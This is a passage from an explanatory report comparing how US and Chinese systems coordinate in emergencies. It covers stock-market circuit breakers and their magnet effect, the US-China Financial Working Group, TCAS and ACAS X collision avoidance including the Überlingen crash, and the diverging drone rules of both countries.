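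Evidence for a magnet effect in real markets is mixed. David Cho and colleagues found that prices in Taiwan sped up as they approached the upper daily limit, but found only weak evidence of this near the lower one. A magnet effect that works mainly on rising prices would do little to explain a crash. David Abad and Roberto Pascual found no magnet effect in Spain, where a share that reaches its limit goes into a short auction. Traders there have less reason to rush because they risk being locked in for minutes rather than overnight.

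The American circuit breaker stopped trading on four days in March 2020, each time after the S&P 500 fell 7%. The index did not fall 13% on any of those days, although it came close on 16 March. This contrasts sharply with China, but it is a weak test of the magnet effect because on three of the four days the index fell 7% within about five minutes of the opening, when traders had little time to see a halt coming.

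The evidence from China is also hard to interpret because it comes from only two days. Investors had other reasons to sell, as the yuan was weakening and a ban on sales by large shareholders was due to expire on 8 January. The Shanghai Composite fell by about another 12% between the breaker's suspension and the end of the month, so the breaker was not the only cause of the decline.

The thresholds were probably the worst part of the design. The Shanghai Stock Exchange had counted 90 days between 2008 and August 2013 on which its main index moved more than 4% within the day, so a 5% threshold was bound to be reached fairly often. With only two points between the 5% and 7% thresholds, traders returning from a halt had good reason to expect the market to close soon. A magnet effect is the most natural explanation for how quickly the index fell those last two points, though ordinary panic could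 also explain it.

LLM trading agents can read an exchange's rules, so they might anticipate a halt as people do. Agents built on similar models might all start selling at the same distance from the threshold. This is conjecture, but a simulation could test it by giving the same agents the same shock with and without a circuit breaker.

### Halts that disrupted prices in August 2015

On 24 August 2015, trading halts in the United States made some prices less accurate. American shares fell sharply at the opening after a large fall in Shanghai that day. The SEC's staff counted 1,278 trading pauses in 471 shares and funds. The market-wide breaker did not trigger, because the S&P 500 never fell much more than 5% below its previous close.

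Exchange-traded funds were the worst affected. Their prices normally stay close to the value of the shares they hold because, when a fund is cheaper than its shares, trading firms buy the fund and sell the shares. The firms can't do this safely when some of the shares aren't trading. Suppose a fund holds shares in ten companies, in equal amounts by value, and trading in three of them is paused. If each of the three could reopen anywhere between its last price and 20% lower, the fund could be worth up to 6% less than the last prices imply. A cautious firm would therefore not buy until the fund's price was at least 6% below that implied value.

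The iShares Core S&P 500 fund briefly fell by about 26%, roughly five times as much as the index it tracks. Many funds then hit their own price bands and paused too, sometimes repeatedly. Each pause followed the rules, but together the pauses drove away the firms that normally keep fund prices in line with the value of their holdings. American exchanges have since changed how they reopen paused securities.

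### The sell-off of November 2026

AI shares fell sharply in November 2026, but the worst days in the reports below did not come close to triggering the market-wide circuit breaker. On 20 November, the S&P 500 closed 3.97% lower after sliding through the afternoon, and the Nasdaq Composite lost 5.57%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Drops Nearly 4% as Nasdaq Leads a Broad Market Selloff* (2026). On 25 November, the Nasdaq Composite was down 3.79% by 11:28 a.m., and the Nasdaq 100 was briefly 20% below its record, according to Reuters' *Nasdaq sinks about 4% as AI rout, fresh Trump tariffs spook Wall St* (2026).

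A 20% fall over several weeks does not trigger the 20% circuit breaker, because the breaker measures each day's fall from the previous day's close. The S&P 500 could fall 6% a day for four days, losing 22%, without a halt. A fall in technology shares triggers a market-wide halt only if it pulls the whole index down far enough. Nvidia was down 8.7% on the morning of the 25th, but a share can fall that far over two hours without leaving its price band, which follows its average price over the previous five minutes.

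The breaker therefore worked as its designers intended when it did not trigger during November's slow fall, but that gives little evidence of how well it would work in a fast one.

### When only one country halts

A halt in one country can move selling elsewhere, because traders still have the same reasons to sell. In Subrahmanyam's model, when the main market halts and a smaller one stays open, traders switch to the smaller one and prices there become more volatile.

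When a halt moves selling to a smaller market, prices there can fall further than they would have in the main market without the halt. Suppose programs are set to sell $2 billion of Chinese shares, and it takes $1 billion of selling to lower the mainland price by 1%. The direct effect is a 2% fall, which becomes 5% with a feedback gain of 0.6. Now suppose the mainland halts trading and a quarter of the selling moves to an offshore futures market, where $200 million is enough to lower the price by 1%. The direct effect there is a 2.5% fall, which becomes 6.25% with the same gain. When the mainland reopens, the lower offshore price can trigger more selling by programs that compare the two prices.

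The trading halt in Shanghai on 7 January 2016 may have pushed selling into other markets on a small scale. Futures on mainland shares kept trading in Singapore after Shanghai closed for the day, and Hong Kong's main index ended about 3% lower. But Hong Kong investors had the same bad news to react to, so the fall doesn't show that the halt pushed selling there.

Hong Kong still has no market-wide circuit breaker like the American one. If a large company's share price moves more than 10% from its level five minutes earlier, trading continues within a fixed price band for five minutes. This limits errors in single shares, but it would not stop broad selling from the mainland or the United States.

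The time difference also limits what a halt can do. If the American market had halted on the morning of 25 November 2026, it would have been about midnight in Shanghai and Hong Kong. Alibaba's New York shares would have stopped trading while the Hong Kong market was closed, but traders could still have sold offshore yuan or Singapore-listed futures on Chinese shares.

They could also have used crypto exchanges, which have no common halt because each sets its own rules for pausing. One of them, Hyperliquid, hosts contracts that track American shares and trade around the clock. An agent that can't sell Nvidia shares in New York could bet against them there, in a much thinner market with automatic liquidations like those of October 2025.

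A halt that covered every linked market would close these escape routes, but it would also spread one country's error to the other. If a halt in Shanghai had also stopped trading in New York in January 2016, a badly designed Chinese rule would have closed the American market twice in four days. Under a more modest arrangement, each exchange would immediately tell the other that it had halted trading, why, and when it expected to reopen.

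### The US-China Financial Working Group

No public agreement between the United States and China coordinates trading halts. The two countries' securities regulators have agreements to share information, but these mainly help them investigate misconduct after it has happened.

The US-China Financial Working Group is the nearest thing the two countries have to a hotline for market emergencies. The US Treasury and the People's Bank of China, China's central bank, set it up in September 2023, and financial regulators from both countries have taken part. At a meeting in Shanghai in August 2024, the two sides exchanged letters on financial stability. They agreed to keep communication channels open during financial stress or operational failures at financial institutions, and exchanged lists of officials to contact.

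This arrangement could be useful in a crisis that lasts for weeks, like that of February 2024. An official in Washington could ask whether Beijing planned to restrict selling, or warn that an American broker with large Chinese positions was failing. The arrangement does not commit either side to halt trading, warn the other before a halt or share records of which programs are selling. A telephone call would also come too late in a flash crash, especially if it was the middle of the night for one official.

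It is unclear whether the group still meets. Its last meeting under the Biden administration was in December 2024, and since then Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng have led the two countries' main economic talks. The contact lists may still exist, but they are little use if the officials on them have changed jobs and nobody has tested the numbers.

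## How aircraft from different countries avoid collision automatically

An American and a Chinese airliner flying head-on at the same height can cover the last nine nautical miles between them in 36 seconds, which leaves the crews and a controller little time to decide which way each aircraft should go. Equipment on both aircraft coordinates this by radio, usually within a second or two, using the same rules whichever countries the aircraft come from.

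### Three layers of protection

Airlines and controllers try to keep aircraft far enough apart that collision-avoidance systems never have to act. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes three layers of protection. The first is route planning, which puts eastbound aircraft at odd thousands of feet, such as 35,000, and westbound aircraft at even thousands, such as 36,000. The second is air traffic control. Controllers watch the traffic on radar and tell pilots to turn, climb or descend if two aircraft will come too close. The third is the collision-avoidance system, onboard equipment that detects a nearby aircraft and orders or makes a last-minute manoeuvre.

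Aircraft still come too close now and then. On 7 November 2026, an Air France jet and an American Airlines jet nearly collided after leaving Los Angeles (Borbon, 2026, *Air France and American Airlines planes nearly collide after taking off*).

The last layer works independently of the controllers, so their mistakes don't disable it. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, also leaves it out when calculating whether separation is safe enough. Otherwise planners could space aircraft closer together and rely on the emergency equipment to prevent collisions.

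Most airliners carry TCAS II (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System). ICAO, which calls such equipment ACAS, requires it on airliners with more than 19 seats or weighing more than 5,700 kg.

### How TCAS II chooses a manoeuvre

TCAS finds other aircraft through their transponders, radios that reply automatically to a signal from the ground or from another aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) explains the process in its booklet on TCAS II. Modern transponders broadcast an address, a number unique to the aircraft, about once a second, and TCAS sends an interrogation to that address. The delay before the reply gives the distance, the reply contains the altitude, and the antenna gives a rough direction. None of this needs satellite navigation, so a jammer that blocks GPS and BeiDou does not stop TCAS from measuring how far away another aircraft is.

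TCAS then estimates the time to the closest approach, written *τ* (tau), from the distance *r* in nautical miles and the closing speed *v* in knots:

*τ* = 3,600 × *r*/*v* seconds

Above 20,000 feet, TCAS issues a traffic advisory, which alerts the pilots to look for the other aircraft, once *τ* drops below 48 seconds. At 35 seconds it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction such as "climb" or "descend". Two aircraft flying head-on at 450 knots each close at 900 knots, or a quarter of a nautical mile per second, so they get the first alert 12 nautical miles apart and the second at 8.75. FAA slides give TCAS's surveillance range as 14 nautical miles, so in this case the aircraft come within range of each other only eight seconds before the first alert.

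Time alone is a poor guide when one aircraft slowly overtakes another. At a closing speed of 20 knots, two aircraft 35 seconds from collision are less than a fifth of a nautical mile apart. TCAS therefore also uses a minimum distance, which is 1.1 nautical miles for a resolution advisory at most cruising heights. It checks the vertical gap too, so two airliners that pass 1,000 feet apart in level flight normally don't trigger an alert.

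TCAS chooses a direction by projecting both a climb and a descent up to the point where the two aircraft will be closest. It assumes that the pilot reacts within five seconds and reaches a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute. With 35 seconds' warning, that moves the aircraft about 710 feet, a little more than the target separation of 600 feet at cruising height. TCAS generally picks the direction that gives more separation, but avoids crossing the other aircraft's altitude if it can. It then picks the gentlest instruction that still gives enough separation.

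If both aircraft carry TCAS, one must also climb while the other descends. With the figures above, this would leave them about 1,420 feet apart, whereas they would gain no separation if both descended. The system that detects the threat first therefore sends the other a restriction. If the first system selects a climb, the restriction rules out a climb for the other aircraft, and its TCAS then selects a descent.

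Occasionally both systems detect the threat at the same moment and pick the same direction. The aircraft with the higher address then reverses its choice. ICAO gives each country a block of addresses, and China's are lower than those of the United States, so in a tie between a Chinese-registered and an American-registered airliner, the American one changes direction. Neither government has reason to object, because the outcome is equally safe whichever aircraft climbs.

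On most airliners, the pilot still flies the avoidance manoeuvre. *TCAS-Alarm über dem Atlantik* (2026) reports that on 10 July 2026, an Iberia Airbus and an Air Europa Boeing were flying towards each other near the Canary Islands, on the same route at 36,000 feet. TCAS alerted both crews and, as its designers intended, the Airbus descended 500 feet and the Boeing climbed 400. Spanish investigators are examining how the two aircraft came to be at the same height.

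### How much the risk falls

Katz and colleagues cite simulations in which TCAS cut the risk of a mid-air collision about 8-fold if one aircraft carried it, and about 62-fold if both did and both crews responded. Of 1,000 encounters that would end in a collision without TCAS, about 125 would still do so in the first case and about 16 in the second. The 62-fold reduction is close to 8 × 8, which is what two safeguards would achieve if they failed independently.

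The FAA reports a smaller reduction using a different measure, the number of near mid-air collisions. Its safety study found that TCAS would reduce these by more than 90%, but would also cause a few, for instance when another aircraft manoeuvres in a way that defeats the advice.

Between 1970 and 2025, the rate of mid-air collisions involving jet airliners fell by a factor of nearly 100, to about one in 650 million flight hours. TCAS accounts for only part of this improvement, because better radar and air traffic control also contributed.

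### ACAS X and its table of costs

TCAS consists of many if-then rules, and changing one can affect the others in ways that are hard to predict. It also gives many unnecessary alerts in busy airspace. Its successor, ACAS X, replaces the rules with a table computed before the aircraft takes off.

The designers describe an encounter as a state *s*. For climb and descent advice, the state includes the difference in altitude, both aircraft's vertical speeds, the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft are too close horizontally. The designers assign a large penalty to a collision and small penalties to issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory. They model the other aircraft's movements as partly random and allow for pilots who react late.

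The computer starts at the moment when a collision would happen and works backwards, a method called dynamic programming. Let *C*ₖ(*s*, *a*) be the expected cost of taking action *a* in state *s* with *k* time steps to go. Then:

*C*ₖ(*s*, *a*) = *c*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × min *C*ₖ₋₁(*s*′, *a*′)

Here *c*(*s*, *a*) is the immediate cost of the action and *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) is the chance that it leads to state *s*′. The sum covers every possible next state, and "min" means the cost of the best action *a*′ from there. The total cost of an action is therefore its immediate cost plus the average cost of what follows, assuming the best choice at every later step. *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022) expresses the same idea with *Q*\*(*s*, *a*), the best value achievable, which the system maximises instead of minimising a cost.

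Suppose the system assigns a penalty of 10,000 to a collision and 20 to an alert. If flying on carries a 1% risk of collision, its expected penalty is 100. If climbing reduces the risk to 0.1%, its expected penalty is 10 plus 20 for the alert, or 30, so the system tells the pilot to climb. If both risks were ten times smaller, the expected penalties would be 10 for flying on and 21 for climbing, so the system would not issue an alert. The real penalties are different, but designers tune them to make the same trade-off between collisions and false alarms.

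The table sometimes gives advice that looks odd, such as waiting when two level aircraft are at almost the same height. If they are still some way apart, it can be better to wait until it is clear which will end up higher. In flight, ACAS X allows for errors in its measurements. It averages each action's penalty over the states the aircraft might be in, weighted by how likely each state is, and picks the action with the lowest average.

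RTCA, the American body that writes aviation equipment standards, accepted ACAS X in September 2018. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports that ACAS X improved significantly on TCAS in safety and alert rates in simulated encounters. ICAO's standards for the airliner version became applicable on 3 November 2022, according to *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV*. ACAS X uses the same coordination messages as TCAS, so an aircraft with the new system can still coordinate a manoeuvre with one that has the old. ACAS X complies with a message such as "do not climb" by adding a very large penalty to every climb.

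The version for larger uncrewed aircraft, ACAS Xu, can also command turns, because many drones climb too slowly to avoid a collision by changing altitude alone. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) lists seven variables for its horizontal logic, including distance, angle and the speeds of both aircraft. The logic chooses a weak or strong turn to either side, or no turn.

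Turns are harder to coordinate than climbs. Two aircraft meeting head-on should turn the same way, such as each to its own right, but when one is overtaking the other, they should turn in opposite directions. If their paths cross at an angle, the best combination is less obvious. ACAS Xu therefore has a second table used only to choose the coordination message. Small drones have their own version, ACAS sXu, though drone traffic management is mainly responsible for keeping them apart.

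### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo jet collided over Überlingen, in southern Germany, although TCAS was working on both. All 71 people on the two aircraft died, according to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's accident investigator. The airliner, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev, was flying from Moscow to Barcelona at 36,000 feet, and the cargo jet, a DHL Boeing 757, was at the same altitude.

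A single controller in Zurich was responsible for both aircraft and for a late arrival at another airport, which he had to follow on a second screen ten feet away. Maintenance had shut down the visual collision warning on his main system and the telephone lines. A German controller saw the danger and tried to call him three times but couldn't get through. The FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* sets out what happened next:

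| Seconds before the collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 43 | Controller tells the crew to descend quickly | |
| 36 | TCAS orders a climb, but the crew keeps descending | TCAS orders a descent, and the crew obeys |
| 29 | Controller repeats the order to descend | |
| 22 | | TCAS orders a faster descent |
| 19 | Controller reports traffic on the right, though the Boeing is on the left | |
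| 8 | TCAS orders a faster climb | |

The Tupolev's copilot pointed out twice that the TCAS instruction was to climb. The captain in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. Both aircraft descended until they collided at 34,890 feet.

Each crew followed its training and manuals. The Tupolev's manual described the controller's instructions as the most important tool and TCAS as an additional one. The company that made the TCAS unit called it a backup to air traffic control, and FlightGlobal noted that Russian regulations at the time also put controllers' instructions ahead of TCAS. DHL's manual followed American guidance, which gave priority to the resolution advisory. The aircraft collided because the crews followed different rules. Either rule might have prevented the collision if both crews had followed it, since the controller had told only the Tupolev to descend.

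A near-collision 17 months earlier had been a clear warning. On 31 January 2001 a controller in Japan mixed up two Japan Airlines flights and told a climbing Boeing 747 to descend. Its crew kept descending after TCAS ordered a climb, while the other aircraft was following its own TCAS's instruction to descend. The 747 dived at the last moment to avoid a collision, and nine people on board were seriously injured.

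ICAO already had guidance that pilots should follow TCAS over a controller, but it was in a list of training objectives sent to governments in 1997. An ICAO paper acknowledges that the main procedures for pilots, as amended in 1993, did not discuss conflicts between the two. On 30 August 2002, ICAO's *ACAS Provisions and Operational Procedures* asked every government to make sure its own rules and its airlines' manuals put TCAS advisories first.

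The rule then changed. The revised procedures for aircraft operations, known as PANS-OPS, require pilots to follow a resolution advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, and forbid them to manoeuvre the opposite way. ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003) describes a second change, to Annex 6 of the international aviation treaty, which from 27 November 2003 required airlines' operations manuals to cover the use of ACAS. Controllers must not try to change an aircraft's path once its pilot reports following an advisory.

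Ignoring a TCAS advisory can be worse than having no TCAS at all, because the systems on the two aircraft coordinate their advisories. The Tupolev's system had sent the Boeing's a signal ruling out a climb, so the Boeing's safety depended on the Tupolev's crew following their own advisory. One critic, writing in FlightGlobal, called mandatory compliance misguided because TCAS can fail when three or more aircraft are involved. He argued that the controller, by mistakenly reporting traffic on the right, had led the Russian crew to believe there was a third aircraft. This is a fair criticism of the software, but the rule does let pilots depart from an advisory that would endanger their aircraft.

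Version 7.1 of the software, published in 2008, is better at recognising when two aircraft are climbing or descending together and reversing its advice to the crew that is following it.

### Where the protection runs out

TCAS can't detect an aircraft without a working transponder, which excludes some gliders and small aircraft, most hobby drones, and military aircraft whose crews choose not to transmit. Controllers depend on the same transponder, so a fault can remove the protection of both TCAS and air traffic control at once. In 2006 a business jet whose transponder had stopped transmitting hit a Boeing 737 over Brazil, and all 154 people on the 737 died. The controllers had lost the jet's reported altitude, and neither aircraft's TCAS gave a warning.

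Below about 1,100 feet, TCAS stops issuing "descend" advisories, and below about 1,000 feet it stops issuing all resolution advisories, which are its instructions to manoeuvre. In January 2025 an American Eagle jet and a US Army helicopter collided at roughly 300 feet as the jet came in to land in Washington, killing 67 people. Katz and colleagues write that TCAS worked as designed, but that its design did not cover an encounter so low. They see the accident as a reason to finish ACAS Xr, a collision avoidance system for helicopters.

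American lawmakers chose a different remedy in November 2026, when they agreed in principle that aircraft which already broadcast their position must also carry a receiver for other aircraft's broadcasts (Noëth, 2026, *US lawmakers reach agreement on mandatory ADS-B In following fatal Washington collision*). This would help pilots notice traffic earlier, but a receiver alone does not coordinate which way each aircraft goes. Two days later, AIN's *Task Group* (2026) reported that safety gaps remained around the airport, including an unresolved conflict over the altitudes of its routes.

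TCAS is also vulnerable to false signals because it cannot check who sent a reply. On 1 March 2025, several crews approaching the same Washington airport received alerts about aircraft that weren't there. Senator Ted Cruz later attributed the alerts to counter-drone tests that the Navy and the Secret Service ran on a radio frequency similar to TCAS's. *Understanding Realistic Attacks on Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2020) considers deliberate interference. Attackers can study the logic in the published standard, just as manufacturers can.

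Aircraft also run different versions of the software. Any two can exchange the basic coordination message, but only versions 7.0 and later can reverse an advisory when the other aircraft also has TCAS. The aircraft with the lower address has to start the reversal, so if it still has version 6.04a, the pair can't reverse the original advisories, even if the other aircraft has newer software.

### Why rival countries accept the same system

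The system requires little of the countries that use it. It only has to prevent a collision in the next half-minute or so, which both sides want. The coordination message reveals only which direction the other aircraft must avoid, so neither side has to disclose its route, its purpose or how the rest of its software works. Firms that run trading programs have no such common interest, because a seller who gets out first gains at the expense of the others.

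The standard is also public and detailed. RTCA publishes it jointly with its European counterpart, and for ACAS X it includes the cost tables and working code. Regulators certify each manufacturer's equipment against it, which makes testing manageable. If ten manufacturers each used their own private method, engineers would have to test 55 pairings, counting each design against itself. With a fixed message, they can test each of the ten designs against the standard, with some further checks on how they work together.

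The Überlingen collision showed that compatible equipment was not enough if pilots had different instructions, and rival states agreed to fix that. ICAO reports that governments widely supported the change, and it published the paper describing the change in Chinese as well. In *On the Use of Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2003), the Interstate Aviation Committee, which coordinates aviation among Russia and other post-Soviet states, asked for crew training to match ICAO's letter and for a way to rule out incompatible commands. It probably helped that the new rule gave no country an advantage.

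### Aircraft that learn their own behaviour

A learned controller is software that learns to fly from data or trial and error, without its designers writing out its responses. Each round of training can change its behaviour. ACAS X's designers didn't write out its responses by hand either. A computer derived them from a model, but the result is a fixed table that anyone with the standard can inspect and run.

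Even ACAS X took a long time to approve. Engineers spent 15 months tuning it, repeatedly simulating encounters and adjusting the logic. They flew 279 scripted encounters while developing the airliner version, then spent nine months testing it in flights across the United States. A drone company that retrained its controller every month could not repeat this work for each release. Simulation is faster than flight testing, but if a near-collision happens once in a billion encounters, a test that samples encounters at random needs billions of runs to estimate the risk. Engineers can reduce the number of runs by simulating mostly dangerous encounters, but only if they know which ones are dangerous for the new controller.

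Mathematical proof can cover cases that simulation misses. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) lists only 16 possible advisories plus "clear of conflict", few enough for researchers to analyse closely. Other researchers have compressed the ACAS X tables into neural networks and used verification tools to check properties such as whether the network always advises climbing when the other aircraft is below and both are flying level. Verification is promising for a network that copies a known table, but much harder for a controller that takes in camera images and chooses freely how to fly, because there may be no agreed list of correct answers to check it against.

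How well ACAS X works also depends on how the other aircraft behaves. Its designers built its table on the assumption that an intruder accelerates at random around its current path, and they drew much of their data on real encounters from nine months of American radar tracks. A learned controller might instead react to the ACAS X aircraft's first movement, perhaps by dodging the same way. The 62-fold reduction in risk was estimated for two TCAS aircraft whose crews follow its instructions, so it provides little evidence about an encounter between an ACAS X aircraft and one flown by a learned controller.

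One form of runtime assurance would keep the benefits of the standard by letting a learned controller fly the aircraft normally while certified collision-avoidance equipment can override it. A Chinese drone and an American one could then coordinate without either side knowing how the other's controller works. The override would have to be absolute. If one controller could follow its operator's instruction instead of the advisory, the two aircraft could repeat the Überlingen collision, and no one could have found the difference beforehand by reading a manual.

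Such an override would cover only the last half-minute or so before a possible collision. Earlier than that, two learned controllers trying to avoid each other could keep turning to the same side, like people meeting in a corridor. The TCAS and ACAS X standards define no message for resolving this.

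## Civil drones and pilotless aircraft under two sets of rules

Most small drones lack the collision-avoidance equipment common to airliners, so keeping them apart depends mainly on each country's rules and on the pilots. American and Chinese software most often interact within a single drone. For example, a surveyor in Ohio may use an app from the American company DroneDeploy to set the route of a DJI drone, while DJI's Chinese software keeps the drone in the air.

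Researchers funded by the FAA found that DJI made more than 96% of the drones they detected in American airspace, while the American maker Skydio made about 1% (Unmanned Airspace's *DJI drones account for more than 96% of US operations*). They used 166 sensors at 64 locations to pick up the identification signals that drones broadcast (DroneXL, 2026), so their figure leaves out drones that don't broadcast, including many homemade ones. Estimates of DJI's share of American sales are lower, at 76% to 90%. The Beijing business school CKGSB cites industry estimates that DJI has over 70% of the world consumer drone market.

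Over 92% of the flights took place within half a nautical mile of the operator, and only 5.3% went above 500 feet, where crewed aircraft routinely fly. But 58% exceeded the applicable limits on the FAA's altitude maps, which cover areas around airports.

On 9 January 2025, a Chinese-made DJI drone struck a crewed firefighting plane over Los Angeles and made a hole in its wing. The plane landed safely. The drone's operator had flown it more than a mile towards the fire and lost sight of it, so the collision was due to his mistake rather than a clash between two automated systems.

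### American restrictions in December 2026

The United States has stopped approving new Chinese drone models, but people can still fly the ones they own. On 22 December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which must authorise almost all radio equipment before anyone can sell it, put foreign-made drones and their critical parts on its list of security risks. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) explains that new models cannot be authorised, but models the FCC had already authorised can still be imported and sold. The FCC later exempted toy drones, some drones cleared by the Pentagon, and drones with enough American content.

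In July 2026 the FCC proposed a further limit that would stop imports and sales of already authorised drones from nine companies, though owners could keep flying them (sUAS News' *Rupprecht Law* (2026)). The permanent rules for already authorised equipment were still pending in October, according to *Covered List Roundup*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. DJI is also fighting its place on a Pentagon list of companies said to support China's military. In August an appeals court ordered a lower court to reconsider the case (Godoy and Freifeld (2026), *Chinese drone maker DJI gets fresh chance to escape Pentagon’s blacklist*).

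Existing Chinese drones can receive software updates until at least 1 January 2029, under a waiver in the FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Extension and Expansion of Waiver* (2026). Without the waiver, the ban would have stopped DJI from fixing faults in drones that Americans were still flying. The waiver also lets DJI keep changing the software in most of the American fleet.

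### The American system

American drones that need registration must broadcast remote identification, which works like a number plate. The drone uses Wi-Fi or Bluetooth to send an identifying number, its position, height and speed, and the position of its pilot or take-off point. Nearby police can use the broadcast to find the pilot. It does little to prevent collisions, because most drones don't receive one another's broadcasts and no rule specifies how they should respond.

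Companies that fly beyond the operator's sight can use a more useful system, in which service providers exchange planned flight volumes. A volume is a block of airspace with a start and end time. Suppose one company's drone will follow a river at a height of 60 to 90 metres from 10:00 to 10:06. Another company, which uses a different provider, wants to fly the same stretch at 75 to 105 metres from 10:04 to 10:10. The two volumes overlap by 15 metres for two minutes. The usual standard resolves this in four steps:

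1. The second provider asks a shared index which other providers have plans in the area. The index records who holds a plan but not its details.
2. It requests the details from the first provider and finds the overlap.
3. It changes its own plan, for example by delaying the start to 10:07, because the first plan was accepted earlier and has equal priority.
4. It submits the new plan with a code proving that it has seen the latest version of the first. If the first plan has changed in the meantime, the index rejects the submission and the provider checks again.

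Software can do all this in seconds. In July 2024 the FAA let two American delivery companies, Wing and Zipline, share airspace near Dallas on this basis. But the system only covers operators who take part. An ordinary drone pilot near an airport gets permission to fly up to a certain height, and a second pilot can get the same permission for the same place and time. Each is then responsible for watching out for the other.

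Drone flights beyond the operator's sight still require individual permission from the FAA. Its proposed Part 108 would replace these permissions with general rules for flights below 400 feet by drones weighing up to 1,320 pounds, according to AIN (2026). The FAA would approve the area of operation in advance (Knobbe Martens). The August 2025 proposal would also accept only drones made in the United States or in a country with a suitable airworthiness agreement, which would probably exclude Chinese models.

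The Part 108 rule isn't final. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 3 December that the rule had been under White House review since 10 July and that its legal deadline was 7 December. The most disputed part is who gives way. Small drones must currently give way to all crewed aircraft. Under the proposal, a crewed aircraft that doesn't broadcast its position electronically would in some circumstances have to give way to a drone. This would not apply near airports and heliports, in busy controlled airspace or over the most crowded areas.

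The FAA reasons that a drone can easily detect an aircraft that broadcasts but may miss one that doesn't. However, the pilot of a non-broadcasting aircraft would have to spot a small drone by eye. The researchers who measured drone traffic noted that slow or hovering drones are especially hard to see, and nearly half of their position data came from stationary drones. The FAA reopened public comments on this part in January 2026. In February, the US Government Accountability Office's *Transforming Aviation* (2026) found gaps in the FAA's planning for how drones will communicate with and avoid other aircraft.

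### The Chinese system

China relies more on registration and official permission. Its interim regulation on drone flights, in force since 1 January 2024, requires every owner to register under their real name, even if the drone weighs less than 250 grams. American hobbyists do not have to register drones that light. China's civil aviation authority runs a national platform, known as UOM, for registration and flight applications. Under a national standard in force since 1 May 2026, a new drone must stay locked until its owner has registered and activated it. About 2.2 million drones were on the register at the end of 2024.

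The regulation controls all airspace above 120 metres, as well as areas around airports, military sites and other sensitive places. Drones of up to 25 kilograms can fly elsewhere without an application, so an ordinary hobby flight there needs no more permission than one in most of the United States. The American height limit is nearly identical, at 400 feet (122 metres).

Some flights need approval even in open airspace, including those that drop objects or that an operator controls through the mobile phone network. The two delivery drones on the river would probably need approval for the second reason. Each company would have to apply by noon the day before. The air traffic authority would see both applications and must answer by 9 p.m. It could approve the first flight and either refuse the second or have it moved to 10:07. An hour before take-off, each company would report that it is ready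 and wait for confirmation.

Customers ordering lunch can't wait until the next day, so companies can get long-term approval for regular flights in a fixed area and submit each day's plan the day before. The authority can then keep two companies apart by giving them separate routes. This is less flexible than the American exchange, but it leaves fewer conflicts to resolve at short notice. It also makes one authority responsible for noticing conflicts.

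China's revised Civil Aviation Law, which took effect on 1 July 2026, gives drones a firmer legal basis than the interim regulation alone. Makers must give each drone a unique product code, and drones need airworthiness approval, with exceptions for smaller ones. When planners divide up airspace, they must take into account the low-altitude economy, the government's term for businesses such as drone delivery and air taxis.

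### When a drone loses contact

A lost-link procedure is what a drone does by itself when it loses contact with its operator. According to CFI Notebook's *Lost Link*, the procedure for a large drone should include a route, heights, places to circle, and places to end the flight if the operator can't recover the aircraft. A small DJI drone has a simpler procedure, which is to return to its take-off point, land or hover. By default it returns, first climbing to a preset height if it is flying below that.

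The lost-link procedure protects other aircraft only if their pilots or controllers know what it is. In the American exchange, when a drone leaves its planned volume, its operator's service provider must publish a new volume so that other providers can react. A hobby drone flying home sends no such plan. If twenty pilots have left the return height at the same default and interference cuts all their links at once, their drones may all head home at the same height.

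Air traffic controllers have a similar problem with larger drones. In 2020 CANSO, an organisation of air traffic service providers, proposed a worldwide transponder code, 7400, for drones that have lost their control link (*Proposal on Issuance of a Secondary Surveillance Radar (SSR) Special Purpose Code*). CFI Notebook notes that older systems may still send 7600, the code for an ordinary radio failure. A controller who sees 7600 might expect a crewed aircraft following the usual rules for a failed radio, when it is a drone about to fly to a holding point.

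A drone's backup can fail along with its control link. In July 2019 a 95-kilogram demonstration drone, the Alauda Airspeeder, stopped responding to its pilot in southern England, and its kill switch didn't work either. British investigators found that it climbed to about 8,000 feet, into airspace used by airliners approaching Gatwick. It then ran out of battery and fell in a field about 40 metres from houses.

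### Geofencing and DJI's change of policy

Geofencing uses a drone's position and a stored map to warn the pilot about a closed area or stop the drone from entering it. A Chinese national standard requires geofencing. The FAA does not, but for years DJI voluntarily stopped its drones from taking off near major American airports and other sensitive sites unless the pilot unlocked the area.

In January 2025 DJI replaced those blocks in the United States with warnings that a pilot can dismiss, as it had already done in much of Europe. The company said the change followed the FAA's principle that the operator is responsible for the flight. It also argued that remote identification now gave the authorities a way to enforce the rules, and that its blocks had delayed legitimate flights, including some by rescue services.

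DJI announced the change four days after the collision with the firefighting plane. Brendan Schulman, the company's former head of policy, warned that it could have a huge effect, especially on pilots who know little about airspace restrictions. Warwick's *Study Highlights Drone Remote ID Limitations* also treats the change as a safety concern, because DJI dominates the American market.

The collision doesn't clearly support either side. The drone's pilot pleaded guilty, and his lawyers said he had relied on DJI's geofencing and it had failed. If so, he clearly thought it would stop him, but it was no substitute for knowing the rules. Without the block, careless pilots lose a common defence, but little changes for deliberate ones, who could often get around it anyway. DJI's reasons are sound for professional operators. For beginners, a block that a qualified pilot could quickly unlock would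 probably have been safer.

### How many drones fail together

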